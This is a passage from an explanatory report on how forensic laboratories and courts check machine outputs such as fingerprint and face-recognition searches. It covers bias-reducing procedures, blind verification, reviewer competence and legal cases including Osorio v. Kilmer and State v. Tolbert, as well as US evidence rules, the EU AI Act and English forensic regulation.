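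The second, third and fourth steps follow the method that Dror and Kukucka set out in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (2021). The method is based on the finding that people can reach different decisions from the same information if they receive it in a different order. An earlier version covered only comparisons, such as between fingerprints or bullets, and required the examiner to analyse the crime-scene item before seeing the suspect's. The expanded version applies to any forensic decision.

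A laboratory using the method judges each piece of information by its biasing power (how strongly it pushes the examiner towards a conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and its relevance (how much the examiner needs it for the task). The laboratory leaves irrelevant information out of the examination and shows the examiner relevant but biasing information late.

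Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, on which low numbers are better. They suggest these ratings for fingerprint work, among others:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the examiner should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mark from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | First |
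| Rankings and scores from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | After a first decision |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Not before deciding |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Not at all |

The ratings are judgements informed by experiments, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify what rating should bar a piece of information altogether. Someone also has to read everything to decide what to withhold. A large laboratory can give this job to a case manager, but in a small one the examiner may be the only person available.

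Some examiners object that knowing about the case makes their decisions more accurate. Confessions are often true, so an examiner who leans towards a match after hearing of one will often be right. But the court will also hear about the confession, and will then count it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) also reports a mathematical analysis in which irrelevant information led examiners to accept weaker matches, which could markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

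The method is harder to apply at a crime scene, because an officer who knows nothing about the incident may not know where to look. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026), a research review, concludes that it is still unclear how to use the method there.

### How Dutch police do it

The Dutch national police's fingerprint system follows much of this order, as Gibb and Riemen describe in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023). Only the examiner who first assesses a mark knows the circumstances of the case. Once a search produces a likely match, two other examiners, who must be from a different region, each analyse the mark separately.

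Examiners colour each feature in the mark green, yellow or red according to how confident they are in it, and then lock the analysis. The system displays the candidate's print only after that. If the print helps an examiner notice another feature in the mark, the examiner colours it blue. Readers of the chart can therefore see how much of the match the examiner found only after seeing the print. The first examiner in the Mayfield case would have had to use blue for the details he found with the help of Mayfield's print.

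If the two examiners disagree, the laboratory asks the police unit whether further review is necessary. If it is, three more examiners can examine the mark and discuss it, and the most cautious opinion stands if they still differ. The unit often says no because other fingerprints have already identified the same person, and the laboratory notes this in its report. Skipping the review saves a good deal of work, but it leaves unresolved a disagreement that a defence lawyer might want to explore.

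An examiner can still guess the earlier conclusion, because marks enter the two examiners' queues only after somebody has called them a hit. The police could remove this clue by adding pairs of prints that they know don't match.

Riemen manages the Dutch system, and the article does not compare error rates before and after these changes. The article is good evidence that a national police force can work this way, but it does not show that doing so reduces mistakes. The FBI also moved towards a fixed order of work, partly in response to the Mayfield inquiry, according to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025).

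### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

To keep the software's ranking from influencing the examiner, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner decides before seeing the scores and original ranks, and must justify any later change of mind in writing. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a stricter option for face searches, in which the examiner never sees the scores or any biographical details about the candidates. Drawing on eyewitness research, it also recommends reminding examiners that the culprit may not be on the list and showing them one face at a time so that they don't simply choose the closest match.

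These are proposals. Dutch police examiners still see the score. Gibb and Riemen say the police are considering whether to remove it and shuffle the list, and that this needs more research. One reason for caution is that a shuffled list takes longer to examine. If the true match is usually in first place, an examiner who works down the ranking can often stop after one comparison. In a shuffled list of 20, the same examiner would need an average of 10.5 comparisons to reach it. But examiners who expect the match in first place may pay little attention to the rest of the list or skip it.

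Showing examiners the score after their first decision lets them use it but doesn't prevent bias. In the face-matching experiments, people still switched to wrong answers when they saw the score. This order does leave a record of the examiner's own opinion, so a court can ask why an examiner changed from "different people" to "same person" within a minute of seeing a 98% score.

### Known-innocent faces

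Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding to candidate lists similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. An examiner who picked one of them would clearly have made a mistake, like a witness who picks a filler from a police line-up. Without these additions, every face on the list belongs to a possible suspect, so a wrong choice is not obvious.

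The main benefit is a measured error rate. Suppose a laboratory adds two such faces to each of 200 searches, and examiners wrongly choose an added face six times. That is 6 errors in 400 comparisons, or 1.5%. If the other eight candidates on a list are also innocent and just as similar to the culprit, the chance that an examiner wrongly picks at least one of them is 1 − 0.985⁸, or about 11%. But the measured rate will usually be too low, because the real candidates are the closest matches from millions of people, and a laboratory will rarely find dead people who look as much like the culprit.

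*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with fingerprints. In the first experiment, 347 students compared a crime-scene mark either with a suspect's print alone or with that print and three fillers.

| Decision | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suspect, who was the source | 67.7% | 38.5% |
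| Chose the suspect, who was not the source | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Said "no match" when the suspect was the source | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Said "no match" when the suspect was not the source | 64.3% | 26.7% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects, mostly because wrong choices fell on fillers instead. A decision against the suspect became stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.9 (38.5 ÷ 13.2) instead of 1.9. But "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence, with its ratio falling from 2.0 to 1.3. The students chose the suspect less often whether or not the print was his, and they were not significantly better at telling whether it matched.

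Participants were also more overconfident with fillers, even though the researchers told them each time they had picked one. A second experiment with forensic science students had the same result. Working examiners would probably choose far fewer fillers. Until someone tests those examiners, laboratories have better grounds for using fillers to measure errors than for using fillers in every case.

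### What a second examiner adds

Blind verification has more support from casework. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the person checking a firearms examination did not know the first result. If informed checkers disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind checkers would disagree in about 9%. Many of the extra disagreements may expose errors that deference would have hidden, but some may be new mistakes by the checker. Scurich and Albright say that researchers urgently need to find out how well blind verification works.

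Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested fingerprint examiners on the same prints months later. The examiners had originally missed 8.8% of the true matches. From the retest results, the researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would have contradicted 81% of these misses. At these rates, the first examiner would miss 88 of 1,000 true matches, and the second would contradict about 71 of those misses and repeat the other 17. A laboratory gets this benefit only if it verifies exclusions as well as identifications.

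The estimate doesn't cover false matches, which may be harder to catch because a real resemblance that misleads one examiner can mislead the next. Many misses, by contrast, came from examiners who missed matches unusually often, so a colleague chosen at random was likely to do better.

The Houston Forensic Science Center uses blind verification in real firearms cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of the first 40 cases. They resolved every disagreement through discussion, without a third examiner. In each case, one examiner may have noticed something the other had missed, or the junior one may have given way. Keeping both original opinions and the reason for the change could help an outsider judge which happened.

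### Who is fit to review

A blind second opinion adds little if the second examiner is poor at comparing faces, and the passport office tests showed that years of practice do not guarantee skill. Practice helps only with feedback, which police examiners seldom get. For example, if an innocent man pleads guilty, the examiner who wrongly matched his face will count the case as a success. The overconfident students in the filler experiments show that feedback is not sufficient either.

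Choosing reviewers who are already good with unfamiliar faces seems to help more than training them. White, Towler and colleagues said in evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021 that this skill is stable and largely inherited, and that training brings only small gains by comparison (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*). Commercial courses are often ineffective, even when participants rate them highly. Employers can test the skill directly, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) advises against choosing experts based on a single test.

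Passing a proficiency test says little about an examiner's skill if almost everyone passes. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the commercial proficiency tests they cite in court. According to Scurich and Albright, the president of the company that sells the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In a harder test that the company set in 2023, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. The gun had fired none of the four, but 22% of the examiners matched at least one to it.

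Examiners are best tested with cases they don't recognise as tests. Houston's laboratory makes up cases with known answers and mixes them into the ordinary workload. This measures how people perform on a normal day and gives them feedback. The laboratory found that, for most disciplines, preparing the samples cost little compared with buying conventional tests. A police force could do the same with face searches, using photographs of volunteers taken with local shop cameras. White, Towler and colleagues recommend testing the software and the staff together, since a vendor's figures cover only the software.

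Many agencies have let people search without any such preparation. The Government Accountability Office's findings on untrained federal users date from 2023, so a court can't use them to determine whether the person who ran a search this year had training. To find out, a lawyer needs that person's own training record and test results.

### When checking becomes a formality

Even competent reviewers can stop checking a tool that is usually right, because the more often its output proves correct, the less closely people look at the next one. Osborne, writing in the *ISHI Report* in May 2026, worries more about this than about dramatic failures. The laboratory can still show a signature for every result after the check has become symbolic. Osborne suggests that laboratories ask, before they buy a tool, what will happen when a person disagrees with it. If anyone who disagrees must give a manager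 a long explanation, few people will do so when they are busy.

Examiners may also lose skill. A fingerprint examiner who no longer marks ridge endings by hand gets less practice at deciding which ones are real, and will need that judgement when the software fails on a smudge. Osborne describes a similar loss from using chatbots to write, based on personal observation rather than measurement. Gibb and Riemen see a benefit in automation, because trainees can gain experience on easy searches while skilled examiners concentrate on difficult marks. A laboratory could check whether skill is declining by having examiners work on a set of test marks without the software every year and comparing the results.

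*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of practitioners using such a tool. Analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency look for sexual offences that the same stranger may have committed, using a database of about 37,000 cases. The tool ranks other crimes by how likely they are to be linked to the one under investigation, and shows five reasons for each ranking, such as distance and similar behaviour. The researchers, some of whom work for the agency, helped to develop the tool.

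Six analysts used the tool on three real series of crimes, in 16 sessions altogether. Eye-tracking showed that they looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they used to find the full record in other databases. In 12 of the sessions they opened a table of the offenders' recorded behaviour at least ten times, nearly always to compare one crime with the original. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts displayed wrong data, an error the developers had missed.

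This is much better than approving a list, but the checks grew shorter. The analysts kept the table open for an average of 2.5 minutes at a time in the first session and about 1.6 minutes in the third. One analyst had it open for a total of 47 minutes in the first session, 19 seconds in the second and 11 seconds in the third. The change may be harmless, since the first series was more complicated and people work faster with a familiar tool, but complacency would also shorten the checks. Data on the accuracy of the analysts' decisions would help tell these explanations apart, but Woodhams and colleagues do not report it.

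The tool ranked the crimes partly by similar behaviour, so even unrelated crimes near the top will tend to look similar in the behaviour table. An analyst can use the table to find a mistake in the ranking, but needs other evidence, such as DNA or a vehicle, to confirm that one person committed both crimes.

### Where to spend limited time

Few agencies can afford two blind examinations of everything, so the level of review should depend on how the output will be used. Each result that could lead to an arrest or a charge, or reach a jury, needs its own full examination. So does each result that would eliminate a suspect, because investigators may never look at that person again. Checking a sample is enough for outputs that only sort material, such as rough transcripts that investigators use to find passages to listen to.

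The Dutch police also base the effort they put into a mark on what it could prove. If an attacker fled from a flat, a mark in blood on the hallway wall gets a more thorough search than one on the inside of the front door, which any visitor could have left.

Reviewing a sample of cases measures how well a process works, but doesn't protect the people whose cases weren't reviewed. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) says that Houston's managers select one firearms case a month for blind verification. If the two examiners would also have disagreed in about a fifth of the other cases, nobody will find out which ones. The laboratory's best response to a high rate of disagreement is therefore to check more cases as well as discuss those in the sample.

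If experts examine only the results that the software marks as uncertain, they will miss any errors among those it marks as certain. Suppose a program produces 1,000 results and marks 100 as uncertain, of which 20 are wrong. Another 9 are wrong among the 900 that it marks as certain. Reviewing only the 100 is efficient, since one in five is wrong, but it misses the other 9 errors, and people are less likely to check a result marked as certain. Those 9 may also be the most dangerous, because the software gives a high score to an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit.

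Reviewers who see only the results that the software rates as uncertain never learn how often the results it rates as certain are wrong. If they also check a random sample of 100 results rated as certain, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the nine errors. They should still examine every result that could lead to an arrest, whatever its rating.

### One face search from start to finish

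Suppose a man breaks into a pharmacy at night, and the owner sends the police a still in which the burglar's eyes are 38 pixels apart. The operator declines to run a face search with it and asks for the original recording, which contains a frame with 75 pixels between the eyes and fairly even light. The laboratory has tested its software on similar frames, so the operator accepts this one. If the recording had contained no better frame, the review would have ended at this step.

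The first examiner receives only the frame. He writes that the burglar's earlobes are attached to the side of the head, that the left eyebrow has a gap, possibly a shadow, and that a cap hides the hairline. He then locks his notes.

The operator runs the search and gets eight candidates. She removes their names, criminal records and scores, adds photos of two similar-looking men who died before the burglary, and shuffles the ten faces. The examiner looks at them one at a time. He rejects nine, including both dead men, and writes that the remaining one gives limited support for a match. The operator then shows him the scores. The software ranked his choice third, and its top candidate had free-hanging earlobes. He looks at both faces again, keeps his opinion and records that he did so.

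The second examiner also describes the frame before she sees any candidates. She then gets four of the faces, and nobody tells her whether her colleague chose any of them. She rejects three and finds the fourth, which he had chosen, inconclusive. The laboratory reports the more cautious opinion and states that the man is a lead, that he was third of eight candidates, and that the examiners differed.

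The investigator doesn't put his photograph in a line-up, because the software picked him for his resemblance to the burglar. She finds out that he works nights at a warehouse 20 miles away, where the door log shows that his card was used to enter at 21:52 and leave at 06:07. He could have lent the card to someone, so she asks for the warehouse's footage, and a supervisor who has known him for years recognises him in it at 02:10. She records why she has ruled him out. The search has taken two examiners most of a day without finding the burglar, and she goes back to the pharmacy's recording to trace a white van that was parked outside.

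## What courts and laws require before machine output is relied on

The law requires much less checking than the investigator and examiners did in the pharmacy example. In the United States a judge reviews the grounds for an arrest, prosecutors must disclose some of their evidence to the defence, and a trial judge decides what the jury may hear. At most of these points the law requires a person to look at the evidence, but it seldom requires that person to know how the software can go wrong.

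### Probable cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars police from arresting someone without probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. This standard is far lower than the one for conviction at trial. To get a warrant, an officer swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit, and a judge usually decides from that document alone. The suspect has no chance to reply, so the judge cannot consider any weakness in the evidence that the officer leaves out.

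The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage. In the earlier example of a face search, the top candidate had about a 40% chance of being the culprit. No rule settles whether 40% is enough, and an officer with a real candidate list doesn't know the figure. Judges instead consider what else connects the suspect to the crime and how candid the officer was.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

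A federal judge in Kentucky applied this test to a face search on 6 November 2026. The fullest account of the ruling is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial. The facts are those alleged by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested.

In August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and the man left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a booking photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, but the court file does not include his reasons.

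Both Osorio and the man at the bank were Black and had facial hair, but the pictures showed different head shapes, haircuts, features and skin tones. Kilmer swore that he had found the booking photograph with investigative tools, compared it with the video and seen that the two men matched, but he didn't mention face recognition.

Police in Florida arrested Osorio on the Kentucky warrant in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody before he got bail. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

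Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless the officer obtained it with statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of the affidavit would not have established probable cause. Judge S. Chad Meredith held that Osorio had alleged enough to meet this exception. The affidavit described the crime in detail, but only the match between the photographs connected Osorio to it. The police department's own policy said that a face search could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so Kilmer had reason to know that he needed more.

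Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had relied on an earlier case in which officers were not liable for failing to verify information from an FBI file. Meredith answered that trusting the FBI's work differs from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result, and that nobody in the earlier case had accused the police of misleading a judge.

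Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He pointed out that no previous decision had held that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith found the principle in older cases about unreliable evidence and reckless false statements, and added that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem without a precedent. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools. Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but considered unquestioning trust in either to be much the same mistake.

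The comparison is useful as a point about candour, but less so for deciding how much weight to give a face search, since a good algorithm with a clear picture can be very accurate. Meredith concluded that the violation was obvious partly because the two men looked so different. A detective who was misled by a close lookalike and told the judge about the search would have a better claim to immunity.

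Nobody has yet proved Osorio's account. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true. If evidence shows that the detective did more than the complaint describes, he could still receive immunity. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

It requires corroboration and independent judgement, but no trained examiner. Kilmer had sworn that he compared the pictures himself, so officially a human had checked the result. If the allegations are true, that check was not a real one. The decision leaves open whether an honest comparison by an untrained detective would be enough when the wrong man looks like the culprit.

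### When a witness agrees with the software

In Detroit, by contrast, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant for her arrest, though she called the arrest troubling. Police had arrested Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up in which the victim picked her picture. She spent ten hours in jail before they accepted that they had the wrong woman. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her.

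The law generally treats an eyewitness identification as strong support for an arrest. But Woodruff's line-up had the same weakness as Robert Dillon's, because the software had already selected her for her resemblance to the culprit. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in Woodruff's case that such an identification is inherently suggestive. An officer can therefore satisfy the court with corroboration that has almost no evidential value.

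Under a June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a face search followed directly by a photo line-up. After a face search, they need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they put that person's picture in a line-up. The settlement resolved a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers arrested in front of his family in January 2020 after a face search wrongly linked him to a theft from a boutique. They kept him overnight before showing him pictures from the shop's cameras, as Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality*.

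This requirement is more useful than a general instruction to investigate further because it identifies the kind of corroboration that fails. The settlement also requires training in the technology's risks. It does not require a facial examiner to approve each search, and it binds only one city's police. In New Jersey, a committee of lawmakers has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

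### State v. Tolbert

An Ohio murder case raises the question of what police must tell a judge when software may well have identified the right man. On 14 February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded someone shooting a man twice in the back. The footage was too poor to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man who resembled the gunman in build, hairstyle, walk and clothing leave the area of an apartment building near the scene. They followed his route to a shop and collected its security video.

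Police sent stills to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a face recognition program that searches pictures collected from the internet. It returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). In the affidavit for a search warrant, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from the centre and that the man was on parole at an apartment in the building. The detective did not mention face recognition or the pictures of other people. Officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and Tolbert now faces a murder charge.

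The case against him depended on several inferences, and the face search supported only one of them.

| Inference | Support that police had before the search | Could a facial examiner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The man in the shop was the gunman | Build, hairstyle, clothing, walk, and presence near the same building | Hardly, because the murder video was too poor |
| The man in the shop was Tolbert | Clearview's result, and detectives' comparison with other pictures of him | Yes |
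| Tolbert lived in the apartment | Parole information, and a man seen going in and out | No |
| Evidence of the murder was there | The gunman's movements near the building | No |

Clearview may have correctly identified the man in the shop even if he had nothing to do with the murder. The word "identification" hid this distinction, so a judge who read the affidavit could easily have thought that the centre had identified the gunman.

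The trial judge excluded the evidence in January 2025. He compared the search result to an anonymous informant's tip that its own supplier admitted was unreliable. Each Clearview report carried a disclaimer telling police to treat results as leads and verify them independently. The disclaimer also barred police from using the results as evidence in "any court filing". This wording may protect the company, but it could discourage an officer from telling a judge about the search, and the judge needs to know about it.

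Prosecutors appealed, and Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the decision in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) because the trial judge had not made two findings required by the Supreme Court's ruling in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The judge must first find that the defendant has proved the officer made a false statement deliberately or recklessly. An omission counts if the officer meant it to mislead or was reckless about whether it would. The judge must then set the false material aside and decide whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause.

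The second step could help the prosecution. A search warrant concerns a place, so police had to show that evidence was probably in the apartment, whatever its occupant's name. Without the Clearview result, the affidavit still described a man who resembled the gunman entering and leaving the building. The defence replies that no camera recorded the gunman entering that building on the night of the murder, and that he went in and out of a different one. It also disputes that the records showed Tolbert on parole at that apartment.

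The case went back to the trial court, and the State has since appealed the exclusion of the evidence a second time. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (April 2026) urged the appeals court to keep the evidence out. The court had not ruled when Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (June 2026) covered the dispute.

*Franks* requires honesty, so an officer who disclosed the search, the other candidates and the disclaimer would comply with it even if no examiner had looked at the faces. Robert Dillon's lawyers make a similar complaint about his warrant application. Missing information about how a report was written was also central to the order releasing Anthony Quidera.

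### Whether the defence ever finds out

Tolbert could challenge the search only because the prosecutor disclosed it. The ACLU brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used face recognition. The Post found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about its use. Even in Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, police recorded 1,377 searches in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, although one case can involve several searches.

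Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains how a case file can omit a search. The file that defence lawyers receive may present a case based on a confession or on property found at the suspect's home, without showing that software first supplied the suspect's name. The lawyers then have no reason to ask about the quality of the probe image or who else was on the candidate list.

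Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must hand over evidence that is favourable to the defendant and could affect the result. The other names on a face search's candidate list could qualify, since one of them may be the culprit. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face search, reasoning that the defence needed them to test its reliability. Many prosecutors take a narrower view of the duty and regard the search as only a lead. Their argument has some force if independent evidence later proves the case, but very little if the only other evidence is a line-up built around the software's choice.

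Disclosure gives the defence a chance to find out whether the police used a competent reviewer, but it does not require the police to use one.

### Expert evidence at trial

Judges examine the reliability of a scientific method mainly when someone offers its result to the jury. In Tolbert's case, prosecutors said they would not use the face search at trial, so the court held no hearing on whether it was reliable. Tools that only supply leads can therefore result in an arrest without undergoing a court's main test of scientific evidence.

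In the US federal courts, that test is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A witness whose knowledge, skill, experience, training or education makes them an expert may give an opinion if the side calling them shows that four conditions are more likely than not to hold:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
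- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The fourth condition matters most for software that works well in general. An expert may show that a DNA program gives sound results for ordinary mixtures and still not meet the condition if nobody has tested the program on mixtures as uneven as the one in the case. Many states have similar rules, while others, such as Washington, use the *Frye* test of general acceptance, under which the court in *Puloka* excluded the enhanced video.

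Rule 702 requires an expert witness to be qualified, but the witness may be qualified in the wrong subject. A police analyst with 20 years' experience of video can qualify as an expert on video without understanding how a neural network fills in a blurred face. The judge has to notice this difference, and usually does so because the opposing side points it out.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

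Rule 702 applies to witness testimony. Suppose a company sues a former employee and offers a program's report that he probably wrote an anonymous letter. The judge would apply all four conditions if an authorship expert gave that opinion, but they may not apply if a manager simply produces the report, because the manager offers no expert opinion. The company would still have to show under Rule 901 that the report is what the company says it is, for example with evidence that the program produces accurate results. That standard is easier to meet, because the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the company's claim. Another rule lets the company submit a written certificate on this point instead of calling a live witness.

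In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers "without an expert witness" and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The proposal exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

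Supporters saw the proposed rule as closing a loophole that let a party avoid a reliability test by not calling an expert. The US Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee that drafted the rule, voted against publishing it, saying existing rules were adequate. Some critics who worry more about AI evidence also opposed it, fearing that a rule for admitting machine output without an expert would encourage lawyers to do so and leave their opponents with nobody to question. Others objected that the proposal did not define a simple instrument, so lawyers could end up arguing about routine records such as a phone's step count.

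In June 2026 the judiciary sent proposed Rule 707 back for more work, and it is not in force. The rule would not have required a human reviewer. A judge would have had to find the output reliable, probably by reading validation studies and statements from the two sides. That might work for a program with published error rates, but it is hard to see how a judge could establish, without an expert, that a language model's summary of one suspect's messages was complete.

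### Questioning a program

Since 2004 the Supreme Court has held that the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses generally bars prosecutors from using an absent person's "testimonial" statement, such as a formal accusation to the police, unless the person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) it applied this rule to laboratory certificates. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) it held that a substitute expert can't avoid the rule by repeating an absent analyst's findings as the basis for their own opinion, when those findings support the opinion only if they are true.

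These decisions protect defendants against statements by people who do not testify. Several federal appeals courts have held that data a machine generates by itself is not a person's statement, so the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not apply to it. The defence can insist on questioning an analyst who writes that two DNA profiles match, but may have no such right when a program produces the same conclusion with no human input.

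The distinction made sense for a machine that measured a blood sample and printed a number. It fits less well when a program's output depends on choices its developers made, such as how to treat a faint DNA peak. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the defendant argued that the source code of the DNA program TrueAllele was a witness against him. New York's highest court rejected the argument, and the program's developer had in any case testified at the trial.

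A lawyer who can't question a program may ask to read its code instead. In 2015, a California appeals court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code because he had not shown enough need for it to override the company's trade secret. But in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access in *State v. Pickett* under a protective order, which lets defence experts examine the code but forbids them to share it. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company's legitimate concern is keeping its code from competitors, and courts already protect other secrets this way.

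However, access to code is easy to overvalue. The earlier DNA cases showed that a threshold can change a result far more than most known coding faults did. Code is even less informative for a face recognition network, so a defence expert would often learn more by running the program on test images like those in the case. Courts could order access for such testing as well as access to code. They have a stronger reason to exclude a result when the company will reveal neither its method nor any records behind the output. An Ohio judge excluded Cybercheck evidence for this reason.

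The right to confrontation guarantees the defence a human to question, but it doesn't ensure that this person understands the software. A good cross-examiner may use this by asking the analyst how the program would behave if the picture were half as sharp. If the analyst can't answer, the jury can see that the human check was worth little.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit than American law about who must oversee the tools. It attaches extra duties to systems it classes as high-risk. For police, these include systems intended to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution, and systems for remote biometric identification, which covers searching a database for an unknown person's face.

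The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. It probably doesn't cover a conventional phone parser, even though a parser produced the false count of 84 visits in the Casey Anthony case. Whether these duties apply to DNA mixture software could depend on whether it counts as AI, which is disputed. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, so a police force might argue that a program for sorting or transcribing recordings is not high-risk.

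| Provision | What it requires | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duty | A design that lets the overseer understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | A person, whose competence Article 26 deals with |
| Article 14, biometric searches | No action on an identification until at least two people have separately verified it | People with the necessary competence, training and authority |
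| Article 26, users' duties | The organisation must assign oversight to suitable people and support them | People with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Article 26, later biometric searches | Authorisation, and no decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output | A judge or an administrative authority, who need not know anything about faces |

The rule that two people must verify a match comes closest to the expert review described in the previous section. But EU or national law can exempt police where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, and the exemption would cover the searches that most often lead to arrests. The Act also doesn't require the second check to be blind.

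The authorisation rule covers searches of recorded images, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification, as distinct from live scanning. Police who look for a particular suspect in such images need approval in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Searching with a frame from a shop camera to find out who robbed the shop may well fall within that exception. The ban on acting solely on the output still applies, but an officer's brief look at the photographs might satisfy it.

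Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on building face databases from pictures collected indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Clearview's gallery, which police used in the Tolbert case, consists of pictures collected from the internet. As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems that were already in use and had not changed significantly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for such uses until December 2027 at the latest, partly because technical standards were not ready. Police may therefore not yet have to meet the requirement for competent oversight.

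An EU law on police data, in force since 2018, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect. Where national law allows such decisions, the person affected must at least be able to get a human to intervene. The AI Act adds that the human must be competent.

### The Forensic Science Regulator's Code

England and Wales regulate forensic work whether or not the tool uses AI. The Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice has had statutory force since October 2023. It applies to a defined list of forensic activities and requires practitioners to validate their methods, show that their staff are competent and keep records that another expert can review. Experts must declare in their reports whether they complied.

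This requires a competent reviewer and covers both the person and the method. A judge may take a breach into account, but a breach doesn't automatically make the evidence inadmissible. That flexibility can be sensible when a small laboratory has done careful work without the right paperwork. It also means a defence lawyer has to notice the declaration and explain to the court why it matters.

The Code's coverage depends on how it defines the activities it lists. An officer who uses software only to decide whom to question may not be carrying out one of them, so the rules are again weakest at the stage when a wrong lead first causes harm.

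### The presumption that computers work

English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It considered the requirement hard to meet as computers became more complex, and thought it caught few real errors. Parliament repealed the section, and an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments took its place.

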